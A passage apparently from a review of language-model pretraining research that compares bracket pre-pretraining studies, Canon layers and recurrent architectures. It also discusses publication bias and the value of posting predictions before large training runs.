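It is therefore surprising that the gain persisted to 100 billion tokens in the other study. The amount of artificial data is too small to explain the disagreement, since the bracket phase used about a billion tokens and the apparent saving at 3 billion parameters was 21 billion. Starting values are a more plausible explanation, because Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary them. The two groups also emphasize different outcomes. Stern and colleagues mainly measure loss on natural text, where Yamaguchi and colleagues claim no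 improvement. Stern and colleagues also report that benchmark scores mostly matched the ordinary model's. Finally, a benefit might appear only above 881 million parameters, but nobody has tested this with well-chosen starting values.

The studies also differ in their controls. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained a control model on 500 steps of ordinary text instead of brackets, then reset the optimizer and learning-rate schedule, as they did after the bracket phase. The bracket model beat this control in 10 of 12 combinations. Stern and colleagues found that such a reset made their natural-text control worse, so they let it train without interruption. The reset may also have put the control in Yamaguchi and colleagues' larger study at a disadvantage.

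Researchers could settle the question by training 3-billion-parameter models with and without brackets, using several sets of starting values and several seeds, and recording both loss and benchmark scores. Until then, the evidence for a lasting gain in large models is promising but depends on one study's settings.

Stern and colleagues also found that the models began to forget the artificial skill as soon as training switched to natural text. Mixing 5% artificial data into every batch prevented this but did not significantly improve the loss on natural text. A model that forgets the bracket task could still keep some useful attention patterns and benefit from them later. But a developer who wants to preserve a particular synthetic skill cannot rely on teaching it only at the beginning of training.

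### Predictions before and after the large run

The record of advance publication for Canon layers is partly good. Part 4.1 claimed that Canon layers help transformers when it first appeared on 2 May 2025. Nobody else could check this at scale until the large transformers became public on 23 July, almost twelve weeks later.

It is less clear whether the synthetic or the large-scale result came first for GLA catching up with GDN. Allen-Zhu added the GDN experiments to Part 4.1 only after NeurIPS had accepted it, and the large recurrent results became public on 9 December 2025. The third version of Part 4.1 already mentions preliminary results at 1 to 8 billion parameters. Publication dates also don't establish when the experiments were run, because an 8-billion-parameter run takes about 80 hours on 512 GPUs and could be finished between two drafts of a paper.

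The order matters most for results that are hard to guess. An informed person might have expected Canon layers to help transformers, because earlier designs already used short convolutions. That a simple recurrent design would catch up with a more elaborate one is much less obvious. A dated prediction of that result, with a threshold for what counts as a match, would have been the most valuable one on the scorecard.

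One group published the grammatical explanation of pre-pretraining, and a second group tested it on larger models and reported that it failed. The retrieval explanation has not yet been tested this well. If it is right, new artificial tasks should help when they require finding a specific earlier position, and researchers can write down which tasks qualify before training models on them.

The file-drawer problem is harder to deal with. Suppose half of all small-scale findings hold up in large runs, and researchers publish 90% of the confirmations but only 30% of the failures. Out of 100 tests, 45 confirmations and 15 failures would be published, so readers would see a success rate of 75%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, because companies may never publish large runs that contradict a small experiment.

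Although the project is open, it doesn't report all of its experiments. Allen-Zhu mentions about a million GPU-hours of development work on the recurrent designs, in addition to 1.2 million for the 64 reported runs. The unpublished work includes the small and medium-sized experiments on the more efficient output gate and the runs that combined attention with recurrent layers, though Allen-Zhu does state that none of those combined runs made two-step reasoning reliable. There is no sign that failures were concealed, but readers can't include the unpublished runs when they count successes.

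A developer could avoid much of this by posting a short list before a large run begins. For each small-scale finding, the developer would list the expected direction, the smallest difference that counts, and the result that would count as a failure. The list should also include when a null result would be inconclusive, for instance if every model scores within 5 points of chance. With that rule, the comparisons at 1.3 and 3 billion parameters on the two-step question without unrelated text would have been inconclusive, and no one who had already seen the scores would have had to make that decision. At 8 billion, only the transformers scored more than 5 points above chance, and whether their lead counted as a confirmation would have depended on the smallest difference listed.
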